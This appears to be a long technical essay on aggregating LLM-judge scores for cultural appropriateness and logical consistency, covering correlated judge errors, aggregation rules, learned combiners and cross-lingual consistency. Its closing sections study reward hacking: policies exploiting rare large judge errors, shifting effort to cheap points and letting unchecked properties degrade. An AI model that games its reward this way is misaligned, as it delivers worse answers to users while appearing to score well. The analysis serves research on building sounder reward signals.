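Disagreement between judges is also an unreliable way to detect errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that shared errors produce no contradiction when they are internally consistent.

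These studies compare judges of the same property, so they don't show how closely a culture judge's errors correlate with a logic judge's. A developer can measure this by subtracting the gold measure from each judge's score and correlating the two sets of errors across many answers. Running the logic judge on a second model as well shows how much of the correlation comes from using the same model for both judges. Suppose, with invented figures, that the correlation between the culture and logic scores falls from 0.70 to 0.50 when the logic judge uses the second model. Sharing a model then explains about 0.20 of the original correlation. The remaining 0.50 is far above the 0.15 between the native raters and the formal check, which suggests that the two models tend to make the same errors. These shared errors matter even more once a developer selects answers by the combined score.

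### Separating quality from style

If the developer can name the shared influence, the partial correlation above can remove its effect. Suppose the culture and logic scores each correlate with answer length at 0.60, another invented figure. Controlling for length then reduces the correlation between the scores from 0.70 to 0.53, so length explains part of the overlap, but most of it remains.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, shows how closely a score can follow length. Three language models, acting as judges, and 151 people rated how verbose 25 other models were. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the people's at 0.44. Part of that gap is noise, because the people's ratings had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for this would raise 0.44 to about 0.79. More worryingly, models' descriptions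 of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings of their behaviour, but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't remove the link with the judges. With 25 models this is suggestive at best, but it fits the idea that models share preferences that a list of surface features won't capture.

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, offer a method that doesn't require naming these influences in advance. It treats the scores from a panel of judges as the product of one hidden quality factor and several hidden confounders, which are influences such as length that affect many judges without being part of quality. The version for numerical scores works in four steps:

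1. Calculate the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and invert it. In the inverted matrix, Θ, an entry of zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once the other judges' scores are known.
2. Split the matrix into two parts, Θ = S − L. S contains direct links between particular judges and is mostly zeros. L contains the links that a few hidden factors create.
3. Take the strongest pattern in L as quality and treat the others as confounders.
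4. Weight each judge by how strongly it reflects the quality factor, and calculate the final score.

The third step is the riskiest because it assumes that quality causes more of the shared variation than any confounder does. If a panel of culture judges responds more to polite wording than to the custom, CARE will treat politeness as quality. When this assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of human ratings. Their mathematical guarantees for this version also require the hidden factors to be independent and to affect the judges in clearly different patterns.

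On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE had the lowest average error of the five methods compared. The headline improvement of 26.8 percent is over a majority vote on one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. A plain average is a more natural comparison for numerical scores, and CARE's improvement over it is about 9 percent on UltraFeedback and averages 17 percent across all six datasets. An earlier workshop version, *From Many Voices to One*, reported an error reduction of up to 25.15 percent. CARE also reduced the effect of deliberately added biases. Adding a fake citation to an answer moved the plain average of the judges' scores by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, but CARE's score by only 0.23.

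Kohli argues that methods like CARE can't overcome the shortage of independent information in a panel, but tested other methods, not CARE. The two positions are compatible, because a method can reduce the error by a tenth or a quarter and still leave most of the shared mistakes.

CARE can't help with a panel of two, because two scores yield only one correlation, and a correlation of 0.70 could reflect any mixture of quality and style. Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 judges, all scoring the same thing. Putting culture judges and logic judges into one panel would be a mistake, because the strongest factor they share may be the halo that the developer wants to remove. A developer could build a separate panel for each property, run CARE on each, and repeat the matrix test on the two results.

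### Consistency across languages against local custom

The two properties can also legitimately conflict. Suppose the logic score includes a test of stable verdicts, which asks a chatbot the same question in several languages and deducts marks if the answers differ. This is sensible for arithmetic, but some correct answers vary by culture. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal, where the usual answer is yes in English and no in Japanese. The test would deduct marks from a chatbot that got both customs right.

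*Coordinates of Capability* (2026) builds this requirement into a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The paper treats a change of language as a change of method, so a valid result should stay the same across languages. But the right answer to a question about customs may change with the language.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tests whether training a model to be consistent across languages damages its local knowledge. Alignment methods bring a model's handling of different languages closer together, and the paper applies four of them to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. It measures shared knowledge with academic questions in six languages, and local knowledge with questions about everyday life from the BLEnD benchmark. It removes the country names from the BLEnD questions so that only the language indicates the place. A question such as "What is the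 emergency number?" then has a different right answer in each language.

All four methods improved the average result on academic questions, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but lowered it on local questions. The method with the second-largest academic gain, 1.9 points, had the largest local loss, 3.4 points. Han and colleagues then adjusted different layers of the model for shared and local knowledge, which improved the balance but didn't remove the trade-off.

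Qi and colleagues found less damage. They trained three models to be consistent on questions whose right answer is the same everywhere, then tested them on questions about local facts. For one of the models, they looked separately at questions whose right answers differ between English and either Chinese or Persian. On those questions, accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, from 56.0, and it rose in Persian. On open-ended questions, accuracy outside English mostly changed little, but it fell by 4.3 points in the worst case.

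The studies' results may differ because their training data did. Han and colleagues mostly used general instructions and answers translated into every language, while Qi and colleagues used narrow sets of quiz questions. The consistency that Qi and colleagues' models learned from these questions carried over only weakly to other tasks, so it was less likely to overwrite local knowledge. A chatbot trained on a combined score would be rewarded for open-ended advice, where Qi and colleagues saw the larger losses. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) presents a method for increasing consistency but warns that enforcing it strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences.

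Consistency can also rise because a model has stopped answering properly. One of the methods that Qi and colleagues tested raised the consistency of the model Aya by 26.5 points on a multiple-choice test, while its accuracy fell by 27.2 points. The model had begun to choose the same letter nearly every time.

A change of answer between languages is sometimes an error. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, studied models that have information about the user. In their example, a British user asks about literature and gets Shakespeare in English but Cervantes in Spanish. The answer should stay the same because the user's background has not changed. Resck and colleagues point out that consistency and attention to the user are separate requirements. A model that gives a Mexican user the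 typical American answer in every language is consistent, but its answer is wrong for that user.

### Do cultures differ in their tolerance of contradiction?

A logic judge might also be culturally biased if people in different cultures reason differently about contradictions. Peng and Nisbett (1999), in *Culture, Dialectics, and Reasoning About Contradiction*, argued that they do. In their experiments, Chinese students liked seemingly contradictory proverbs, such as "too humble is half proud", more than American students did, and were more likely to find fault on both sides of a dispute. When two research findings seemed to conflict, American students favoured the more plausible one even more strongly than before, while Chinese students gave both some credit.

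Later tests have been less favourable. Friedman, Chen and Vaid (2006), in *Proverb Preferences Across Cultures*, used the original proverbs and a new set, and found no difference between Chinese and American participants in their liking for contradictory ones. Mercier, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Do Easterners and Westerners Treat Contradiction Differently?*, revisited two of the original experiments, added a third, and found that Chinese and French participants behaved alike. Chan (2000), in *Formal Logic and Dialectical Thinking Are Not Incongruent*, objected to the theory itself, arguing that people can look for truth on both sides of a dispute without accepting that a statement is both true and false in the same sense.

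This evidence is too weak to justify a looser standard of consistency for some cultures, but a logic rubric can still favour one style of argument. Sprejer and colleagues' rubric gives its top mark only to answers that make every step explicit. That is a rule about presentation, and a reader who shares the writer's background may find such an answer laboured. A judge may also mistake a concession for a contradiction, as in "Open it now, although waiting wouldn't be rude." This is a realistic worry because, in Kohli's results, when all nine models were wrong, about half of their mistakes were false reports of a contradiction, although contradictions made up only 16.5 percent of the pairs.

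A developer can test for this by writing the same argument in two styles. One version of Y might give the advice first and then spell out each premise. The other might describe the occasion, grant that waiting would also be considerate, and leave the reader to connect the givers' wishes with the advice. Readers from each culture should confirm that both versions recommend the same act for the same reason. Both versions should then get the same score for internal consistency. If only the score for explicit steps differs, the developer can decide whether to keep requiring explicit steps, and should call this a requirement of style.

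### Contradictions and differences in context

Two pieces of advice contradict each other only if they concern the same situation. Let o(s) mean "you should open the gift at once in situation s". Then o(Germany) and ¬o(Germany) can't both be true, but o(Germany) and ¬o(K) can if K is a country where people expect gifts to stay wrapped. A judge that overlooks the situation reduces the second pair to o and ¬o and reports a contradiction. A formal verifier also reports one if the translation leaves out s.

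| Advice A | Advice B | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| German office, asked in German: open it now | Same office, asked in Korean: wait until you get home | Contradiction |
| German office: open it now | Office in country K: wait until you get home | Legitimate adaptation |
| Colleagues are watching: open it now | Colleagues left it on your desk with a note: open it whenever you like | Legitimate adaptation |
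| No country given, asked in German: open it now | No country given, asked in Korean: wait until you get home | Undecided; each answer should state which country it assumes |

The test set should include all four types, and some items should mention the situation several sentences before the advice, where a judge may miss it. The developer should report how often the judge wrongly finds a contradiction in each type.

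An error in the logic judge is easy to miss in the multitrait-multimethod matrix. If the judge marks down answers because they adapt to local custom, its scores will fall where the culture scores rise. The correlation between the two will drop, perhaps from 0.70 to a value that looks acceptable, and the judges will appear to measure different things even though the logic judge is wrong. A low correlation is therefore a good sign only if each score still agrees with an independent measure of the same quality.

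## Choosing a rule for combining the scores

Statisticians also merge several scores into one when they build composite indicators, which are single numbers that rank countries or universities on several measures. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides this work into a series of choices. A developer with a culture score and a logic score has to put them on comparable scales, decide whether a high score on one should make up for a low score on the other, choose a combining rule that fits this decision, and set the weights.

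### Comparable scales

The logic rubric of Sprejer and colleagues runs from 0 to 4. A culture score that predicts the share of people who would accept the advice runs from 0 to 1, so an average of the raw scores would mostly reflect logic. Dividing the logic score by 4 gives both scores the same range, but a 0.6 for logic might still not be as good as a 0.6 for culture.

The handbook describes several ways to rescale measures. Min–max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so the results run from 0 to 1, but one extreme value can distort them. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives every measure the same spread. Ranking keeps only the order of the items, so extreme values don't distort the results, but it discards the distances between items.

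With all three methods, an answer's score depends on which other answers are in the set. If the developer applies min–max scaling to the four answers about the farewell gift and averages each answer's two scaled scores, Z comes first with 0.75, Y second with 0.62, and W and X tie for last with 0.50. Without X, Z would have the lowest culture score, which would scale to 0 instead of 0.5. Y would then come first with 0.53, ahead of W and Z with 0.50, so removing X would change the winner even though X had tied for last.

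The developer can avoid this by calculating the scaling constants once, on a large reference set, and keeping them fixed. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, note that standardisation makes it harder to compare an index between years if the mean and spread change. In training, the policy's answers change from one batch to the next, so rescaling each batch separately would keep changing the weight of cultural appropriateness relative to logical consistency.

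Better still, the developer could give both scores a unit that means something outside the set. For example, the logic score could be adjusted to predict the share of trained readers who would accept the argument. A score of 0.6 on either scale would then mean six people in ten. The developer would still have to decide how to trade one share against the other.

### Whether one property may compensate for the other

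A weighted mean allows full compensation, since a gain on one score can offset a loss of the same weighted size on the other, whatever the level of either score. The OECD handbook illustrates this with two imaginary countries, one scoring 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures and the other scoring 6 on all of them. Both have an ordinary average of 6. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, is 2.14 for the first country and 6 for the second. The geometric mean also gives a country more reason to work on its weaknesses. Raising one of the first country's scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19 percent, while raising one of the second country's scores from 6 to 7 increases its geometric mean by only 4 percent.

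The United Nations made this change to its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income. Until 2009 the index was a weighted arithmetic mean. The 2010 version is

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3).

The new mean was meant to stop treating the three components as perfect substitutes. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, it affected the index's implied trade-offs more than any other change made at the same time. Some critics objected that it made Africa look worse than it should. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, a post on the website of New York University's DRI, people responsible for the change replied that critics should judge the method by its principles, not by which regions it favours.

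That is a fair reply, but the principles include trade-offs that are easy to miss. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, warned that the new version of the index had greatly reduced some of its implicit valuations and that most users would probably not realise it. The same can happen when combining two judges' scores. Suppose an answer's culture score rises from 0.8 to 0.9. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean always rises by 0.05. The geometric mean rises by 0.054 if the logic score is 1.0, but by only 0.024 if it is 0.2. A policy trained on the geometric mean would therefore get less than half as much reward for improving the advice in a badly argued answer as in a well-argued one, though the developer may have wanted only to punish imbalance.

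Under either mean, a high score on one property can still make up for a fairly low score on the other. It is hard to see why it should in the case of the farewell gift. Someone who follows X's advice takes the gift home unopened, which is just as awkward however logical the argument was. If the developer decides that logic must never make up for wrong advice, then according to the handbook neither mean is suitable. The handbook suggests a method that, in its basic form, uses only how the options rank on each measure. This is of little use with two scores, because whenever they rank two answers differently, the method can only declare a tie or follow the score with more weight. A developer with two judges needs a rule that limits compensation, such as a minimum or a gate.

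### Ranking the four answers

The table shows four rules applied to the invented scores. The gate rejects any answer with a culture score below 0.7 and ranks the rest by logic score.

| Answer | Culture | Logic | Equal mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | Gate, then logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.3 | Rejected |
| Y | 0.8 | 0.7 | **0.75** | 0.75 | **0.7** | **0.7** |
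| Z | 0.6 | 1.0 | **0.80** | **0.77** | 0.6 | Rejected |

Z comes first under both means, and Y comes first under the minimum and the gate. Each rule makes a different assumption about the value of the scores.

The equal mean gives a point of culture the same weight as a point of logic at every level. Z wins because it scores 0.2 lower than Y on culture but 0.3 higher on logic. Under the geometric mean, a small gain in culture raises the combined score l/c times as much as the same gain in logic, where c is the culture score and l the logic score. That ratio is 3.3 for X and 1.7 for Z, so the rule penalises X heavily but Z too little to change the winner. Even the harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance more, puts Z ahead of Y by 0.750 to 0.747.

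Using the minimum assumes that only the weaker property matters, so an answer with 0.7 on both scores ties with one that has 0.7 and 1.0. Using the gate assumes that logical consistency can't make up for cultural fit below the threshold, and that extra cultural fit above it doesn't improve the result, so W gains nothing from its 0.9. The result depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.6 Z would pass and win, and at 0.85 only W would be left. If repeated runs of the culture judge varied with a standard deviation of 0.1, Z would reach 0.7 in about 16 percent of runs and would then beat Y.

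The rules also differ in how they depend on the scales.

| Rule | Changes of scale that never alter the ranking |
|---|---|
| Weighted mean | Adding a constant to either score |
| Geometric mean | Multiplying either score by a positive constant |
| Minimum | The same order-preserving change to both scores |
| Gate, then logic | Any order-preserving change to either score, if the threshold moves with it |

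A developer who uses the geometric mean therefore has to know what a score of zero means. Suppose the culture judge never scores below 0.2, and the developer stretches the scale so that 0.2 becomes 0 and 1 stays at 1. Y then ranks first, with 0.72 to Z's 0.71, although neither answer has changed.

Y's win is not by itself a good reason to choose the minimum or the gate. Correcting the scores is safer than relying on a rule that happens to hide the fault, because a vague answer with 0.75 for culture and 1.0 for logic would beat Y under every rule in the table. In the invented panel, 85 percent accepted Y's advice and 40 percent accepted Z's. If these shares replace the culture scores, Y also wins under the equal mean, by 0.78 to 0.70. Multiplying each logic score by coverage, the measure of how many relevant claims an answer makes, reduces Z's logic score to zero and puts Y first under all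 four rules.

### Weights and real influence

The weights in a weighted mean determine how much gain on one score offsets a loss on the other, although developers often present them as a statement of importance. With weights of 0.6 for culture and 0.4 for logic, a gain of 0.3 on logic offsets a loss of 0.2 on culture. The OECD handbook makes this point about both arithmetic and geometric means, and adds that equal weighting is also a choice of weights.

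How much a score influences the ranking depends on its spread as well as its weight. If the scores are uncorrelated, the share of the combined score's variance that comes from score i is

Sᵢ = wᵢ²σᵢ² / Σⱼ wⱼ²σⱼ²,

where w is a score's weight and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the culture judge gives almost every answer between 0.65 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the logic scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. With equal weights, logic supplies 0.04/(0.0025 + 0.04), or about 94 percent of the variance. The developer may say that the two properties count equally, but the combined score is close to being a logic score.

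Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who averages three indicators of staff performance: publications, teaching and administration. If they are uncorrelated and publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications account for 78 percent of the variation in the average and the others for only 11 percent each. (The paper gives 1.6 percent for each of the others, but its own variances of 7, 1 and 1 yield 1/9.)

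Standardising the three indicators doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, each accounts for 66 percent of the variation in the average, and publications for only 23 percent. These shares total more than 100 percent because teaching and administration partly account for the same variation.

An earlier version of the paper, *Ratings and rankings* (2011), measured the same effect in published indices. In the 2009 HDI, the weights ranged from 11 to 33 percent, but the four indicators were so strongly correlated that all had roughly the same influence, and the paper calls the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 percent but only about 9 percent of the total influence. The three parts of the 2010 HDI had nearly equal influence,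 as intended, but they would have had it under an arithmetic mean too, so choosing a mean is separate from balancing influence.

If the culture scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the logic scores 0.20, weights of 0.8 for culture and 0.2 for logic would give the two scores equal influence. But the larger weight also amplifies the culture judge's random error. If the standard deviation of 0.05 combines real differences of 0.03 with random error of 0.04, error makes up 64 percent of the culture score's variance. For best-of-N selection, the developer should measure the spread among answers to the same question.

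Some targets for relative influence require a negative weight. Suppose the scores are standardised and correlate at 0.70, as in the invented matrix, and the developer wants culture to have four times the influence of logic. Even with a weight of zero, logic would account for 49 percent of the variation in the combined score, so culture can have at most about twice its influence unless logic's weight is negative. The formula in *Ratings and rankings* gives weights of 1.44 for culture and −0.44 for logic, which would penalise answers for good reasoning. The developer would do better to reduce the overlap between the judges.

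It is also unwise to set weights by asking people which property is more important. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to methods for decisions with multiple criteria, call this a common but critical mistake, because the question has no clear meaning until one says how much of each property is at stake. The alternative is to ask people to choose between whole answers and work out the weights from their choices. Let w be the weight on culture and 1 − w the weight on logic. Someone who prefers Y to Z implies that

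0.8w + 0.7(1 − w) > 0.6w + 1.0(1 − w),

which means that w is above 0.60. Preferring Y to W implies that w is below 0.67. So a weighted mean puts Y first only if the culture weight lies in this narrow range. With the geometric mean, the range is 0.55 to 0.74. A developer who picked 0.5 or 0.7 as a round number would get Z or W from the weighted mean.

### When a sum can represent a person's judgement

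Further choices may contradict each other, so that no weights fit them all. The developer could then try a more flexible sum, in which each score first passes through its own curve. A person's preferences have an additive value function if there are two functions, v for culture and u for logic, such that the person prefers an answer with scores (c, l) to one with scores (c′, l′) exactly when

v(c) + u(l) > v(c′) + u(l′).

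The weighted mean is the special case in which both curves are straight lines. The geometric mean also fits this form if no score is zero, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the ranking.

An additive value function requires that the person can compare any two answers and that, if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. It also requires independence, which means that their preference between two levels of one property doesn't depend on the level of the other. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that most gourmets violate independence when they choose red wine with beef and white wine with fish.

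Culture and logic can violate it too. A reader may prefer a strong argument to a weak one when the advice is right, because it explains what to do, but prefer the weak argument when the advice is wrong, because it is less likely to persuade anyone. The first preference requires u(1.0) > u(0.3), and the second requires u(0.3) > u(1.0). No sum can represent both, and neither can the minimum or the gate, because improving an answer's logic never lowers its rank under either rule. A rule for this reader needs a term that depends on both scores, such as l × (c − 0.5), which rewards logic when the culture score is above 0.5 and penalises it when the score is below 0.5.

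With only two properties, the preferences must meet the Thomsen condition as well as independence. This condition concerns three levels of each property. If a person is indifferent between (c₁, l₁) and (c₂, l₂), and also between (c₂, l₃) and (c₃, l₁), they must be indifferent between (c₁, l₃) and (c₃, l₂). If we write the first two indifferences as equations between sums and add them, v(c₂) and u(l₁) cancel, which leaves v(c₁) + u(l₃) = v(c₃) + u(l₂).

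A person who values balance can easily fail this test. Suppose someone's judgement of an answer matches the average of its mean score and its lower score. This rule satisfies independence because raising either score always improves the result.

| First answer (culture, logic) | Value | Second answer (culture, logic) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | 0.55 | (1.0, 0.4) | 0.55 |
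| (0.8, 0.7) | 0.725 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.625 |

The person is indifferent in the first two rows, so the Thomsen condition requires indifference in the third. But there the person clearly prefers the answer with Y's scores, 0.8 and 0.7. No choice of weights or curves can make a sum reproduce these three judgements.

The OECD handbook describes independence as necessary and sufficient for an additive rule, but with only two properties the Thomsen condition is also needed. With three or more properties that matter, it no longer has to be checked separately, provided that the scales are fine enough to find exact matches and no difference is infinitely large compared with another. Gonzales shows that independence doesn't guarantee the Thomsen condition when only two of the properties have such fine scales, so adding a yes-or-no score to the culture and logic scores may not remove the need to check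 it.

Many judges give only a few different scores, which makes exact matches rare. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a ranking of nine combinations, with three levels on each of two properties, that satisfies independence and contains no ties but still has no additive form. In such cases, the developer can write each of a person's choices as an inequality, as with Y and Z above, and use a standard linear programming tool to check whether any values satisfy them all. If none do, the developer must find out whether the person made a mistake or really judges the two properties together.

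### Learning the rule from examples

A developer can also fit the combining rule to examples instead of choosing it by hand. Faustino and his hackathon team did this with ten judges and 10,000 pairs of prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. Llama 3.1 405B scored each pair while playing one of eight randomly chosen characters, and these scores became the targets. The team then trained a generalised additive model (GAM) and a small neural network to predict the targets from the judges' scores. The GAM passes each judge's score through a smooth curve and adds the results, while the neural network can also model interactions between the scores.

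The neural network reached an R² of 0.57 and the GAM 0.56, compared with 0.24 for the plain mean. R² is the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions account for. It also falls when predictions are too high or too low overall. Such errors don't change which answer ranks first, so a difference in R² can exaggerate the benefit for selection.

The later paper by Sprejer and colleagues used 2,000 examples and 14 characters, and rescaled the mean to match the targets.

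| Combining rule | R² in the later paper |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.578 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| Rescaled mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Best single judge | 0.353 |

After rescaling, the learned rules' lead over the mean fell from about 0.33 to 0.08. The examples and characters had also changed, so rescaling may not explain the whole drop, but the first comparison clearly made the mean look worse than it had to. The GAM, an additive value function with ten properties, did almost as well as the neural network, so ignoring interactions between the scores did little harm, at least for these targets.

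The GAM's fit depended on whose preferences it predicted. It reached 0.695 for the average of all 14 characters' scores. For single characters, it ranged from 0.442 for a child to 0.693 for a student. All of these target scores came from a language model, not from people.

The ten judges scored truthfulness, harmlessness, helpfulness, honesty, explanatory depth, instruction following, clarity, conciseness, logical consistency and creativity. None scored cultural appropriateness. Logical consistency was among the five judges that contributed most to the GAM, while harmlessness, honesty and explanatory depth contributed least. This ranking is based on statistical significance, which measures how confidently an effect can be distinguished from zero, not how large it is. But the first version of the project showed a similar pattern. The GAM's output rose steadily as the scores for relevance or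 reasoning rose, but stayed flat or fluctuated as those for harmlessness, privacy and bias did.

Sprejer and colleagues also tested the rules on faulty data. When they distorted the judges' scores, for instance by making the judges too generous, the plain mean's R² fell by up to 40 percent, while the learned rules stayed fairly stable. Faulty targets did more harm. R² stayed above 0.50 when 30 percent of the targets had random noise, but it fell below 0.40 when half of them came from characters who scored consistently too high or too low, or avoided extreme scores.

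The distortions of the judges' scores kept the answers in the same order, so a learned rule could largely undo them by adjusting its curves. Optimisation creates a harder problem because it finds answers that a judge ranks too high, and adjusting the curve for that judge cannot correct the ranking.

### Why a good fit on ordinary answers is not enough

A learned rule can also leave out a property because it rarely goes wrong in the examples. Suppose, with invented figures, that 990 of 1,000 answers give acceptable cultural advice and 10 give wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers people's ratings by 5 points, and all other differences between answers contribute a variance of 4, which the other scores predict perfectly. The wrong advice adds only 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 0.25, to the variance, so a rule without the culture score would still reach an R² of 0.94.

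A policy trained on this rule loses no reward when it gives wrong advice. It might come to give wrong advice in half of its answers, perhaps because wrong advice is easier to argue for. The rule would then overrate those answers by about 5 points, although its R² on the original examples would still be 0.94. Something similar may explain the weak response to harmlessness, since a judge's score can't contribute much to the fit if few of the answers are harmful.

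The developer needs to add answers that are good on one property and bad on the other, such as X, and have people rate them. More examples like the existing ones wouldn't help much. It also makes sense to require that the learned rule never gives an answer a higher score because its culture score fell. Faustino suggests putting a fixed rule, such as a threshold, on top of the learned one. A culture threshold of 0.7 would stop X, which scores 0.3, but it would not stop an equally wrong answer that the culture judge scored 0.8 for its polite wording.

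## How optimisation exploits a combined score

Every rule for combining the two scores overrates some answers, and selecting or training for a high combined score makes those answers more common. A test on ordinary answers can't fully measure this effect, because those answers weren't selected or trained to score well. Selection favours answers whose scores are too high by chance, and training improves whatever raises the score most easily. Properties that no judge checks can get worse without lowering the reward.

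### Selecting on a noisy score

Suppose that an answer's combined score P is its true quality T plus a random error e. Measure P and T from their means, and assume that T and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ_T² and σ_e². The best prediction of T from P is then a straight line through zero, whose slope is the covariance of T and P divided by the variance of P. Because P = T + e, the covariance is σ_T² and the variance is σ_T² + σ_e², so

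E[T | P] = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_e²) · P.

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better than average.

If two judges' errors each have variance 1, averaging their scores gives an error variance of 0.5 when the errors are uncorrelated and 0.9 when their correlation is 0.8. With a target variance of 1, this correlation lowers the factor multiplying P from 0.67 to 0.53.

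Errors shared between the judges also raise the selected answer's expected score while lowering its expected quality. The highest-scoring of 16 answers scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, that answer has an expected score of 2.16 and an expected quality of 1.44. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected score rises to 2.43 and the expected quality falls to 1.28.

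Combining a culture judge and a logic judge probably works less well than these figures suggest, because T is then the average of two qualities. If the qualities are unrelated and each has variance 1, T has a variance of only 0.5, and the factors become 0.50 and 0.36.

Noise of this kind can't make selection harmful by itself, because expected quality still rises with the score, though more slowly. A constant error does no harm, since adding the same amount to every answer's true reward leaves the ranking unchanged, an example given in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026). A policy can end up worse than it started only if the errors favour particular kinds of answer or some errors are very large.

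### Rare but very large errors

When errors in the score are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare, so an answer with a very high score is usually good as well as helped by error. Heavy-tailed errors have a probability that falls more slowly than exponentially as they grow. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is not, an extreme score is most likely due to one huge error, and the expected quality of the top answers falls back towards the average.

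Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed how errors in the reward affect training with a KL penalty. The penalty deducts reward in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how far a policy's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty lets the policy reach ever higher true quality. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the original model. The reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light-tailed errors.

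A judge that scores from 0 to 1 can't make an infinitely large error, but a rare, large error has a similar effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that one answer in 100 contains a phrase that makes it outscore all the others, although such answers are only of average quality. Best-of-4 selection would pick one of them 4 percent of the time, best-of-16 15 percent, and best-of-100 63 percent. With more candidates, the choice would be little better than a random pick. A validation set of 200 answers would contain about two of these answers, which the developer could easily dismiss as noise.

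### Points that cost little

Training also changes which answers a policy writes, and a weighted sum makes some changes much more profitable than others. Suppose that a policy can put a limited amount of effort E into improving its answers, and that each unit of effort adds a to the culture score or b to the logic score. If the policy puts x units into culture and the rest into logic, a weighted mean with weight w on culture rises by

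wax + (1 − w)b(E − x).

The reward is linear in x, with slope wa − (1 − w)b, so splitting the effort never gives a higher reward than putting it all into either culture or logic. The reward is highest when all the effort goes into culture if the slope is positive, and into logic if it is negative.

In an invented example, a unit of effort adds 0.05 to the culture score, because improving the advice requires knowledge of German customs. It adds 0.20 to the logic score, because deleting a doubtful claim is enough. If the two weights sum to 1, culture gets no effort unless its weight exceeds 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20), or 0.8. In practice, returns diminish, so with equal weights the policy would turn to culture once another unit of effort on logic added less than 0.05. But the developer rarely knows these gains, and both change during training, so weights that reflect how much people care about each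 property don't determine which one improves.

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) describes this problem in employment contracts, where an employer can measure some of a worker's tasks better than others. Strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest, so a fixed wage can be the better contract. For a developer who trains on a score, the closest equivalent to a fixed wage is to train on the score less.

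A language model doesn't get tired, so "effort" needs some translation. Training reinforces what the policy already does some of the time, which makes familiar behaviour cheap. Population geneticists describe a similar process with the replicator equation. If a share p of answers shows some behaviour, and this behaviour earns g more reward than the alternatives, then in the simplest version

dp/dt = k · g · p(1 − p),

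where k is the speed of learning. Suppose that half of a model's answers remind the user to drink water and 5 percent make a difficult medical decision correctly. If both behaviours earn the same extra reward, the reminder initially spreads about five times as fast, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and 0.05 × 0.95 is about 0.05.

Some evidence suggests that real training runs follow this pattern. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation of this type to predict, from measurements taken before training, whether a misbehaviour will become more common or die out under different reward functions. In a related equation, a reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. Across 318 training runs, this equation's predictions for the separate components of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. In a combined score, the property whose scores vary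 more will therefore tend to improve faster, which adds to the influence that spread already has on the ranking.

### Properties that no judge checks

A property that no judge checks has zero weight in the combined score. Improving it does not raise the score, and a policy can let it get worse for even a slight gain in a property that is checked. In the farewell example, neither the culture judge nor the logic judge scores whether the answer helps the user decide what to do.

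Leaving a property out of the score is usually unsafe, even if it tends to accompany the ones that the judges do score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that when a policy may choose at random among answers in any proportions, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies alike.

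A score can be hackable even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and scores of 0, 0.9 and 1. A policy that gives the best answer 60 percent of the time and the worst answer 40 percent of the time has an average quality of 0.6 and an average score of 0.6. If training leads it to give the middle answer every time, its score rises to 0.9 but its quality falls to 0.5. Further training should lead it to the best answer, so the harm would be temporary. Unhackability is a very strict standard, and a score that fails it can still be useful.

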